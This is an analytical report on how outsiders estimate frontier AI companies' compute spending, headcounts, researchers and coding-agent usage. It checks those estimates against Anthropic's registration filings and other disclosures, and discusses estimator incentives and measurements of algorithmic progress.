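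Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive, and it may be weaker than their comparison suggests. MiniMax's higher share of R&D compute spent on final runs comes largely from Hailuo 02, a video model, and distilling text from Claude would not have saved many experiments on that model. OpenAI's share comes mostly from GPT-4.5, and would be about as high as MiniMax's if that model's cost were at the top of its estimated range. Even at MiniMax, more than three quarters of R&D compute went to something other than final runs, so the company evidently still needed a great many experiments, though copying may have made them cheaper or more successful.

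## Estimating staff, hiring and the use of coding agents

AI companies need people to design and interpret experiments as well as chips to run them. Outsiders can often find out how many people a company employs, but they usually have to guess how many of them do research. Coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct code over many steps, now do part of the researchers' work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some data on their use of these agents.

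### Counting employees

Official filings give the most reliable counts. Anthropic's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Its headcount therefore grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year.

Some filings count more or fewer people than a company currently employs. The earliest OpenAI figure in Epoch AI's database, 52 people in 2016, comes from a tax form that gives the number of people the nonprofit employed at any point in the year, so it includes anyone who left before December. Other filings cover only one subsidiary. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million.

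Outsiders can't reliably work out a company's headcount from its staff costs, because so much of the pay is in shares. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $6.3 billion. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 per employee for GPT-4's developers. At that level, $6.3 billion would pay for about 19,000 people, more than three times Anthropic's actual headcount. Personnel expenses were about $2.6 billion higher than a year earlier, and EconoTimes attributes $1.9 billion of the increase to stock-based compensation.

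The best figures for OpenAI as a whole come from the press. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi), an organization chart published by The Information, listed more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 that year. An updated chart in July, also titled *OpenAI* (Palazzolo), still showed roughly 4,500. If OpenAI had hired steadily toward its target, it would have had about 5,900 by then, so either hiring was slow or the chart repeated an old number. OpenAI probably has more than 4,500 employees in December 2026, but how many more is unclear. Epoch AI has the same problem when it calculates revenue per employee, because its latest staff counts are older than its latest revenue figures.

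Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff and leaves out workers such as part-time data contractors, so its totals depend partly on what each company outsources. In March 2026, xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data. Other developers mostly buy this work from outside firms, so it adds less to their headcounts than to xAI's.

Google and Meta employ many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, so Epoch AI counts only the main AI division where there is one. Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI is still difficult because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside DeepMind. Some Google employees who build AI products may also work outside DeepMind.

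### Why counts of OpenAI's staff differ by a factor of two

Market research firms sell headcounts compiled largely from online professional profiles. Their numbers for OpenAI were similar to press figures until about the end of 2023, but since then the press figures have been about half as high. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the 4,500 in The Information's chart the following month.

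Nobody has fully explained the gap, partly because the firms don't publish their methods in enough detail. A count based on profiles could be too high if contractors list OpenAI as their employer or former employees don't update their pages, or too low because some staff have no public profile.

Vendors also make errors when matching profiles to legal entities. Revelio Labs assigns the 10,021 employees to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and classifies the foundation as a financial services business. Its separate entry, *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, gives the operating company only 464 employees in December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500, which is implausibly low for an AI developer. Another vendor's page, Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), gives a total of 2,659 employees but places 5,012 in New York.

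The press figures are more credible. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers, and OpenAI's plan in March to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year would make little sense if it was about to have 10,000 in June. Filings haven't settled OpenAI's headcount because the British accounts cover too small a part of the company. The two kinds of estimate had already been converging for Anthropic, and its registration filing now provides an official number.

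### From employees to researchers

A company's total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and at AI companies these groups have been growing quickly. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. At OpenAI, 7% of the openings were in research and 28% were in sales and related work.

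These shares give very different estimates of the number of researchers depending on who counts as one. If OpenAI's 4,500 employees had the same mix of jobs as its openings, 315 would be in research roles. Counting everyone outside sales as a researcher would give 3,240, more than ten times as many.

The lower figure is probably too low, because job openings show where a company is expanding, and OpenAI started as a research laboratory. The higher figure includes finance and legal staff, so it is certainly too high. OpenAI's own definition would give a figure between the two. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "researcher" as any member of the company's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Another company might count many of them as engineers or managers.

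Lists of authors and contributors avoid the problem of job titles, but they don't show how much time each person spent on a model. GPT-4's 284 contributors may have done the work of only 57 full-time employees. The lists also leave out researchers whose projects the company never published. Economic models that use the number of researchers to explain AI progress therefore depend heavily on how the modeler defines "researcher".

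### Job postings

Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Companies delete postings when they fill or cancel a position, and many postings stay up for less than three weeks, so a monthly check would miss some. A daily record also shows when a company started to recruit for a new kind of work.

Job openings can reveal research priorities, as Denain and Hutcheson's snapshot from March 2026 shows. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and for another that makes realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods in which models learn from simulators or by playing against themselves. It also had 21 openings related to its own AI chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics. Anthropic had none for chip design,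 but it was hiring people to oversee data centers that other companies build.

Job postings are much less useful for measuring how much research a company does. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single posting can lead to one hire, ten or none.

The number of job postings can differ greatly from the number of people a company plans to hire. OpenAI planned to grow by 3,500 employees in 2026. Its 21 chip openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Hiring one person for each would have provided only a fifth of the planned growth, and less if some hires replaced people who left. OpenAI must have expected to hire several people from some postings, or to publish many more during the year.

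Some job postings seem to be kept open for ongoing hiring. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small job-tracking service, listed 749 openings in August 2026. One for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years, and another for an alignment researcher had been open for two years. OpenAI may have hired many people through them or very few. When a posting disappears, FirstIn can't tell whether OpenAI filled it or withdrew it.

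Changes in the shares are also easy to misread, because a category's share of openings can fall while its number of openings rises. Over the year to March 2026, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and research made up 12% at the end. These shares alone don't show whether Anthropic was hiring fewer researchers. If research had fallen from 20% to 12% of openings while the total doubled, for example, the number of research openings would have risen by a fifth.

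### Coding agents at OpenAI

Coding agents make headcounts a less complete measure of research labor. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the list prices outside developers pay to use its models. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day.

Heavy users raise the average well above the median. If both figures describe the same group, the top tenth contributes at least $700 a day to the average per researcher, and the next 40% contribute at least $240. The average was then at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. The cost for the whole company depends on who counts as a researcher. It would be at least $74 million a year with 315 researchers and at least $760 million with 3,240. The larger sum is about 1.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected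 to spend on compute in 2026. These totals are minimums, because the true average could be much higher than $940 a day.

In October 2026, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the researchers' usage, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. They used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through a series. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth forms a straight line. A breakpoint fit draws separate lines for different periods and chooses the dates of the breaks so that the lines match the data as closely as possible. The slope of the last line gives the recent doubling time. For growth along one such line, the formula is:

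doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(final value ÷ initial value)

Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use. It was near zero through February, rose to about $50 by April and $150 by June, stayed at $150 to $165 into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. These approximate readings give very different doubling times for different periods:

| Period in 2026 | Median daily use | Approximate doubling time |
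|---|---|---|
| April to June | $50 to $150 | 5–6 weeks |
| June to July | $150 to $165 | Little growth |
| Late July to late August | $165 to $600 | 2–3 weeks |
| April to late August | $50 to $600 | 6 weeks |

A doubling time of about a month is within this range, but the exact result depends on where the last break falls. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the recent growth was a one-time effect of a better model. Either way, monthly doubling can't last long, since a year of it would raise the median from $600 to almost $2.5 million a day.

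Token counts provide a check that doesn't depend on prices. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, so output was doubling at least every five to six weeks even before the jump in late July.

### What the dollar figures leave out

OpenAI's own usage costs it less than the list price, which has to cover profit and other costs as well as the chips. With a gross margin of 60%, for example, $600 of usage at list prices would cost the company $240. The list price is a better guide to what OpenAI gives up if it is short of chips and could have sold the capacity to customers. Prices can also distort the trend, because researchers who switch to a more expensive model raise the dollar total even if they use no more tokens.

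Usage also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do, because failed attempts use tokens too. OpenAI finds that agents' success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown, so agents were not necessarily the cause.

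Agents' running time has similar limits. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, they ran for less time than the humans worked. One researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every employee hour by August, an even higher ratio. The OpenAI figure covers only its research organization, and the two companies may count agent hours differently, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers rely more on agents. Wilmers and colleagues also find that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Because people's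 attention limits how much of that output a company can use, agent hours can grow much faster than useful work.

Agents may also change what hiring data mean. Junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of agents has grown, and its hiring managers have been putting more emphasis on judgment and autonomy relative to technical expertise. Fewer openings for junior engineers could therefore mean that agents are doing some of their work, not that the company is doing less research.

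## How the estimates compare with later disclosures and with one another

In October 2026, outsiders could compare several years of estimates with Anthropic's own accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a registration statement (Form S-1) to sell shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2, with accounts through September. The company warns on the amendment's cover that the information may still change.

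### Anthropic's compute bill

Before the filing, estimators relied on press reports that Anthropic had spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The matching line in the accounts is "compute and infrastructure", which covers research and service to customers. It may also include costs that don't appear on a cloud provider's bill, so a small gap between the reported and disclosed figures wouldn't prove the press reports were wrong.

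The quarterly accounts narrow down the total for 2025:

1. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for the first half, which leaves $2.05 billion for the third quarter.
2. In the first half of 2026 the bill was $8.945 billion. Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.
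3. If spending rose throughout, the last quarter of 2025 cost between $2.05 and $3.3 billion, and the whole year between $6.4 and $7.7 billion. Steady growth would put the year at $7.0 billion.

| Year | Press-based figure ($ billions) | Based on the accounts ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.433 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | About 1.7, if growth was steady from 2023 to 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.8 | 6.4–7.7, probably about 7.0 |

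The press figure for 2025 holds up well. The 2024 figure looks high, because it would mean that spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and less than threefold in 2025. Growth may have been that uneven, or the 2024 figure may have been a projection that Anthropic didn't reach.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2024 hardly depends on the year's total spending, because it uses the spending rate in December. The bill for the first half of 2025 implies a rate of $4.7 billion a year around the start of April. Three months earlier, the rate would have been $3.2 billion if spending was already growing as fast as it did in the summer of 2025, or $3.8 billion at the slower growth that the press figure implies. Epoch AI used $3.58 billion.

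The accounts suggest that spending was running at about $11.8 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's $11.3 billion. At the price of $1.45 per H100e-hour used earlier, that would pay for 930,000 H100e instead of 890,000, still well short of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI calculated from OpenAI's claim about Anthropic's power capacity. The accounts therefore support the spending figures but not the number of chips.

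A difference in scope between two figures can easily look like an error. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, by the journalist Ed Zitron, reported from leaked bills that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion with Amazon through September 2025. The accounts show $4.381 billion for the same months, but they also include Google and every other supplier. If both figures are right, Amazon received 61% of the money. Epoch AI's model attributes 52% of Anthropic's power at the end of the year to Amazon's Trainium chips. This is compatible with Amazon's 61% share of spending because Amazon also rents out Nvidia chips.

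The split between research and serving customers is harder to compare. Downing reports that most of the bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Epoch AI had estimated inference at $2.7 billion in 2025, or 40% of compute. The customers' share is lower in the later figure, although usage grew enormously between the two periods and might have been expected to raise it.

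On the newer figures, Anthropic spent less than 18 cents on compute to serve customers for each dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents on Epoch AI's figures for 2025. Some of the fall is probably due to accounting, because Epoch AI's figure was Anthropic's whole cost of revenue, which can include more than chips. Some could be real, because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute.

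The accounts also allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's staff costs, which Epoch AI could not separate out in its breakdown of the company's spending. Epoch AI started from a projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of $9.7 billion, of which $2.9 billion was not compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives personnel costs of $489 million for the third quarter of 2025. Together with the figures for neighboring periods, this implies personnel costs of $1.5 to $2.3 billion for the year, or 53% to 80% of the costs other than compute. The range is rough, partly because the accounts include pay in shares and the projection may not have.

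### Growth in dollars and growth in compute

Using the new accounts, You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's annualized compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, $39.5 billion, was 91 times its total for 2023, which works out to 4.2-fold growth a year, almost the same as You's estimate.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because its 2026 figure is a plan. Greg Brockman said the company would spend $50 billion that year. If that is accurate and spending tripled over the year, OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $57 billion a year by mid-August, and Anthropic's rate was about 70% of OpenAI's, compared with 42% for 2025 as a whole.

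Anthropic's computing power has probably grown more slowly than these sums suggest. Its third-quarter bill was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, but $5.0 billion of it went on short-term compute, which the company says costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. At long-contract prices, the bill would have been 3.6 times as high if short-term compute cost twice as much, and 3.2 times as high if it cost three times as much. Both figures assume that Anthropic bought no short-term compute a year earlier. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with OpenAI much faster in spending than in computing power.

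Forecasts of Anthropic's power capacity also differ. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI cites third parties who expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each. A year-end figure from Anthropic or its suppliers would be a good test of these forecasts, because the two ranges don't overlap.

### Revenue and future commitments

Press reports about Anthropic's revenue were accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together the company's finances before the filing became public, used a reported revenue figure of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the accounts show $4.731 billion. Zitron's article estimated revenue of $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and the actual figure was $2.545 billion.

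Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend vary much more. In September 2026, The Information added up public statements and earlier reports and got $517 billion over about ten years, for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙). Three weeks later, Reuters saw a draft prospectus with $518 billion of compute commitments, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

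That match is limited evidence that The Information's tally was accurate, because the two totals may cover different commitments. Anthropic largely cannot cancel the commitments in the draft, but the tally included up to $45 billion for SpaceX under a contract that either side could end with 90 days' notice. The tally may also have missed unannounced deals.

Later totals were higher. Forlini counts $542 to $567 billion in the October filing, and separately mentions up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centers. Adding all three gives $788 to $813 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) may have reached its figure of roughly $800 billion this way. A week later, the amendment gave $895.4 billion, including short-term contracts and leases that had not yet begun. The increase from the first tally of $517 billion reflects both wider definitions and new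 contracts, so it doesn't show how accurate that tally was.

The amount due soon is a better guide to Anthropic's near-term compute. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for the preceding twelve months was about $21 billion. If nearly all the commitments are for compute, the company has contracted for more than three times as much spending, close to the fourfold growth of recent years.

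### The forecast of a $1 billion profit

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. PULSE's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, an automated news summary, repeated the forecast as a profit already recorded, although the quarter was not over. In November, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million.

SemiAnalysis's headline did not specify a measure of profit, and the result depends on which one is used. The accounts support at least five:

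| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Net result | −23.3 |
| Operating result | −0.6 |
| Operating result before stock-based pay | +0.5 |
| Operating result before donation-matching charges | +1.4 |
| Adjusted operating result, before both | +2.5 |

Most of the net loss came from a $21.9 billion revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments, which has little to do with selling AI. Stock-based pay came to $1.1 billion, and donation-matching charges, for charitable contributions that Anthropic did not make in cash, came to about $2 billion. Adding both back to the operating loss gives $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, the adjusted margin that Anthropic reports.

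If SemiAnalysis meant adjusted profit, its forecast was correct and even too cautious. If it meant ordinary operating profit, the forecast was wrong, but only because of the donation charges, which a forecaster who studies chips and prices could hardly have predicted. That error would therefore be poor evidence against SemiAnalysis's compute figures. Still, a headline about "profit" could easily mislead an investor who took the word in its usual sense.

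Even reports published after the quarter ended differed on profit. Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg for revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. The amendment gave almost the same revenue, $16.956 billion, but an adjusted profit $0.7 billion higher. Bloomberg's numbers may have been preliminary or may have excluded fewer costs.

### DeepSeek's chips and its $5.6 million training run

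When DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, the company's stated cost of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 seemed to contradict SemiAnalysis's figures. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that its hardware had cost more than $1 billion.

The first number multiplies the training run's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff, and it does not measure what DeepSeek paid for hardware. The run used 2,048 chips, so a company with 50,000 could have done it on about 4% of its fleet. Both numbers can therefore be true, but neither shows DeepSeek's annual R&D spending.

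DeepSeek later reported an even smaller sum, $294,000, for its reasoning model R1. That covers only the additional training on top of DeepSeek-V3. Building such a model from scratch would cost about 20 times as much, even before counting research.

The main disagreement is about the size of DeepSeek's fleet, which can't be determined from its training costs. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis published a figure of 50,000 Hoppers, a category that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100. SemiAnalysis attributed about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s to DeepSeek, with H20s making up most of the rest. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the whole fleet would be equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, spoke of 50,000 H100s, which would have about twice as much computing power. His figure may not be independent confirmation of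 Patel's, which had already been published when Wang spoke.

The hardware cost doesn't provide independent support either, because anyone who accepts the chip count will get about the same cost. At the prices Epoch AI uses ($28,200 for an H100 or similar chip and $12,200 for an H20), the chips alone would cost $930 million, and servers and networks would bring the total above $1 billion.

DeepSeek-V3's share of the fleet's time is a weak test of the fleet estimate. In a year, 20,000 H800s and H100s provide 175 million chip-hours, and the DeepSeek-V3 run used 1.6% of that. By Denain and Wu's central estimates, final training runs took 12% to 23% of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. Two things could partly explain DeepSeek's lower share: it trained other models, and SemiAnalysis believed that it shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Still, the low share suggests that DeepSeek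 had fewer chips for research than the estimate implies, or that many of them arrived late.

### Which site reached a gigawatt first

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called xAI's Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center in the headline of their SemiAnalysis article, while it was still under construction. Two months later, Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to reach one gigawatt of total facility power first, in January 2026, and Colossus 2 to follow in February. In January, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the first gigawatt training cluster.

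Epoch AI's later estimates make Musk's announcement very hard to believe. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s at the end of December, which need about 230 megawatts of IT power. A second group of the same size arrived by April, bringing the site's IT power to about 460 megawatts, or 645 megawatts for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. In August its IT power alone was 946 megawatts, so the whole facility passed one gigawatt between April and August.

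New Carlisle was much further along than Colossus 2 at the end of 2025. Its Trainium chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, would need roughly 600 megawatts of IT power, or a little over 700 for the whole facility. The campus is unlikely to have reached a gigawatt in January, but it needed to grow by only about 40% to get there, while Colossus 2 had to triple. Epoch AI's order, with New Carlisle first, looks more likely to be right than SemiAnalysis's, though Epoch AI's dates for both campuses were probably too early.

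Public evidence does not fully establish the order, which could differ between facility power and IT power. Both sites now exceed one gigawatt by either measure.

Epoch AI had also expected Meta's Prometheus to reach a gigawatt of facility power in May 2026 and Microsoft's campus near Atlanta to come close in March. At the end of November, the two facilities had only about 810 and 760 megawatts, at a PUE of 1.2. Satellite images were evidently more reliable for estimating what companies had built than for predicting when they would finish.

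### Agreement between estimators who share inputs

Epoch AI draws on SemiAnalysis for some of its estimates, so similar numbers from the two are not fully independent confirmation. Epoch AI takes some chip prices and the power rating of the GB200 from SemiAnalysis, and it relied mainly on the firm for Huawei's output in 2025. It also considered the firm's estimates when it guessed how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI laboratories.

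Two estimates that share an incorrect input can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't confirm the input. Suppose two estimators divide the same $75.3 billion of Nvidia revenue by the same price per chip, and that price is 10% too low. Both will get 2.97 million chips instead of 2.67 million.

The risk of counting the same evidence twice is greatest for quantities that companies don't disclose, such as Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips. If SemiAnalysis's view of that share influenced Epoch AI's guess, anyone who averages the two will double-count some of the evidence. The risk is smaller for OpenAI's compute, because Epoch AI's power-based and spending-based models start from different disclosures.

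Checks against companies' own numbers are more informative, and their results are mixed. Epoch AI's estimates came within 2% of Nvidia's chip count and Oracle's power figure for Abilene, though neither test was blind. Epoch AI also overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 fleet by 79%.

Disagreement between estimates can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI, two analysts with the same evidence could differ by 10% to 25% on OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute just because they treat chips run by cloud partners differently.

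### Funding and incentives

SemiAnalysis's customers may gain or lose money when its numbers become public. The firm also needs access to people inside the companies it covers, which could make it reluctant to publish findings those companies would dislike. Its defenders can argue that customers who pay for data want it to be right, and that its restrictions on staff trading reduce the most obvious conflict. The first argument is stronger for the paid models than for the newsletter, which also serves as advertising and benefits from striking headlines.

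Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders at the time, admitted that the organization should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement before OpenAI announced o3. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

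The affair shows that a contract with a company Epoch AI studies has kept it from telling readers something they needed to know. It doesn't show bias in Epoch AI's compute estimates, which separate evidence supports. Epoch AI's public code helps readers find biased assumptions, but not information that Epoch AI has agreed to keep confidential.

Epoch AI has a less direct connection to Anthropic through its main donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Sacra lists Moskovitz among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Nothing in the comparison with Anthropic's accounts suggests that Epoch AI has favored the company. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power may be somewhat too high, but that number came from a competitor's memo.

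The companies' own incentives are probably a larger source of error, and not all of them encourage exaggeration. OpenAI wanted investors to see a wide lead in compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to appear prudent. taekim quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", and argues that the company had underestimated demand. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter supports that criticism. A Chinese company may have reason to understate how many chips it has if some arrived in violation of American export controls.

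Announcements of future projects deserve particular suspicion, but some turn out to be financed. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing from later disclosures. The debt shows that lenders took the plan seriously, though not that any chips are working.

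A company that files accounts with regulators still has a strong interest in how investors read them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion. Anthropic can't safely invent its compute bill, but it can choose to emphasize revenue per dollar of compute and an adjusted margin of 15% rather than its operating loss.

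## Using the estimates to explain the speed of AI progress

Researchers use outside estimates of compute and staff to study why AI has improved so quickly. They ask how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute, whether a shortage of compute limits research, and what would happen if compute grew more slowly. An error in an estimate can cancel out in these calculations or become much larger, depending on the question.

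### Algorithmic progress

If a new model matches an older one with a third of the training compute, its developer must have used better methods or better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. They usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. They can't observe it directly, because developers change their methods and their compute at the same time. Instead, they estimate how much of the improvement more compute would explain, and credit the rest to algorithms:

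algorithmic progress = compute growth that would explain the whole improvement ÷ actual compute growth

Suppose the best score on a test rises by 12 points in a year while the leading models' training compute grows fivefold. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points when methods stay the same, adding 12 points would take about 16 times as much compute. Algorithmic progress then accounts for the remaining factor of 16 ÷ 5, or about three. If ten times as much compute adds only 8 points, that factor is about six, and if it adds 6 points, the factor is 20.

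The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and accuracy in predicting standard texts. They then fitted a formula in which the prediction error falls as a model's "effective" parameters and data increase:

error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

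Each effective quantity is the actual quantity multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and these rates measure algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell 2.7-fold each year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). They calculate that better algorithms had the same effect from 2014 to 2023 as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a millionfold.

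The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this can bias the result. If developers with better methods also use more compute, the formula attributes part of their advantage to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress, while if they use less compute, it overestimates progress. The differences between developers may be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

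Newer estimates use tests of general ability instead of text prediction, and most of these estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

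Trend lines fitted to so few models are very sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall more than 200 million-fold a year. But if the estimate for GPT-5 were five times too low, the two models would have used about the same compute, and the comparison would show no progress.

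*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe, to isolate the effect of compute. Its main estimate is sixfold a year, rising to about ninefold (range 3 to 40) among the models with the best algorithms. The result depends on the choice of models, because extra compute raised scores less in Meta's Llama 3.1 family than in the two earlier Llama generations.

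*The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of using open models, which any cloud company can offer, and removes the part of the decline that comes from cheaper hardware. The remaining decline is about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This is useful independent evidence because it doesn't rely on estimates of training compute, although it measures the cost of running models, not of training them.

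### Progress that depends on scale

Most of these calculations treat a better algorithm as saving the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the type of network developers commonly used for language before transformers. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in the smallest runs, and the saving grew to a factor of 29 in larger runs.

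Extrapolating to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the total gain to three sources:

1. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers saved a factor of 352.
2. A better balance between model size and training data saved a factor of 3.7.
3. All other innovations they considered saved a factor of 2.6.

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two grow with scale and make up 88% of the logarithm of the total. But the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the result to runs of about 10²² FLOP requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the analysis, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

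If these gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models without changing its methods. The models' efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because the models would always be twice as efficient as those.

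Much of what looks like algorithmic progress might therefore stop if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their compute. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different improvements. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because no leading developer has yet worked for long with fixed compute.

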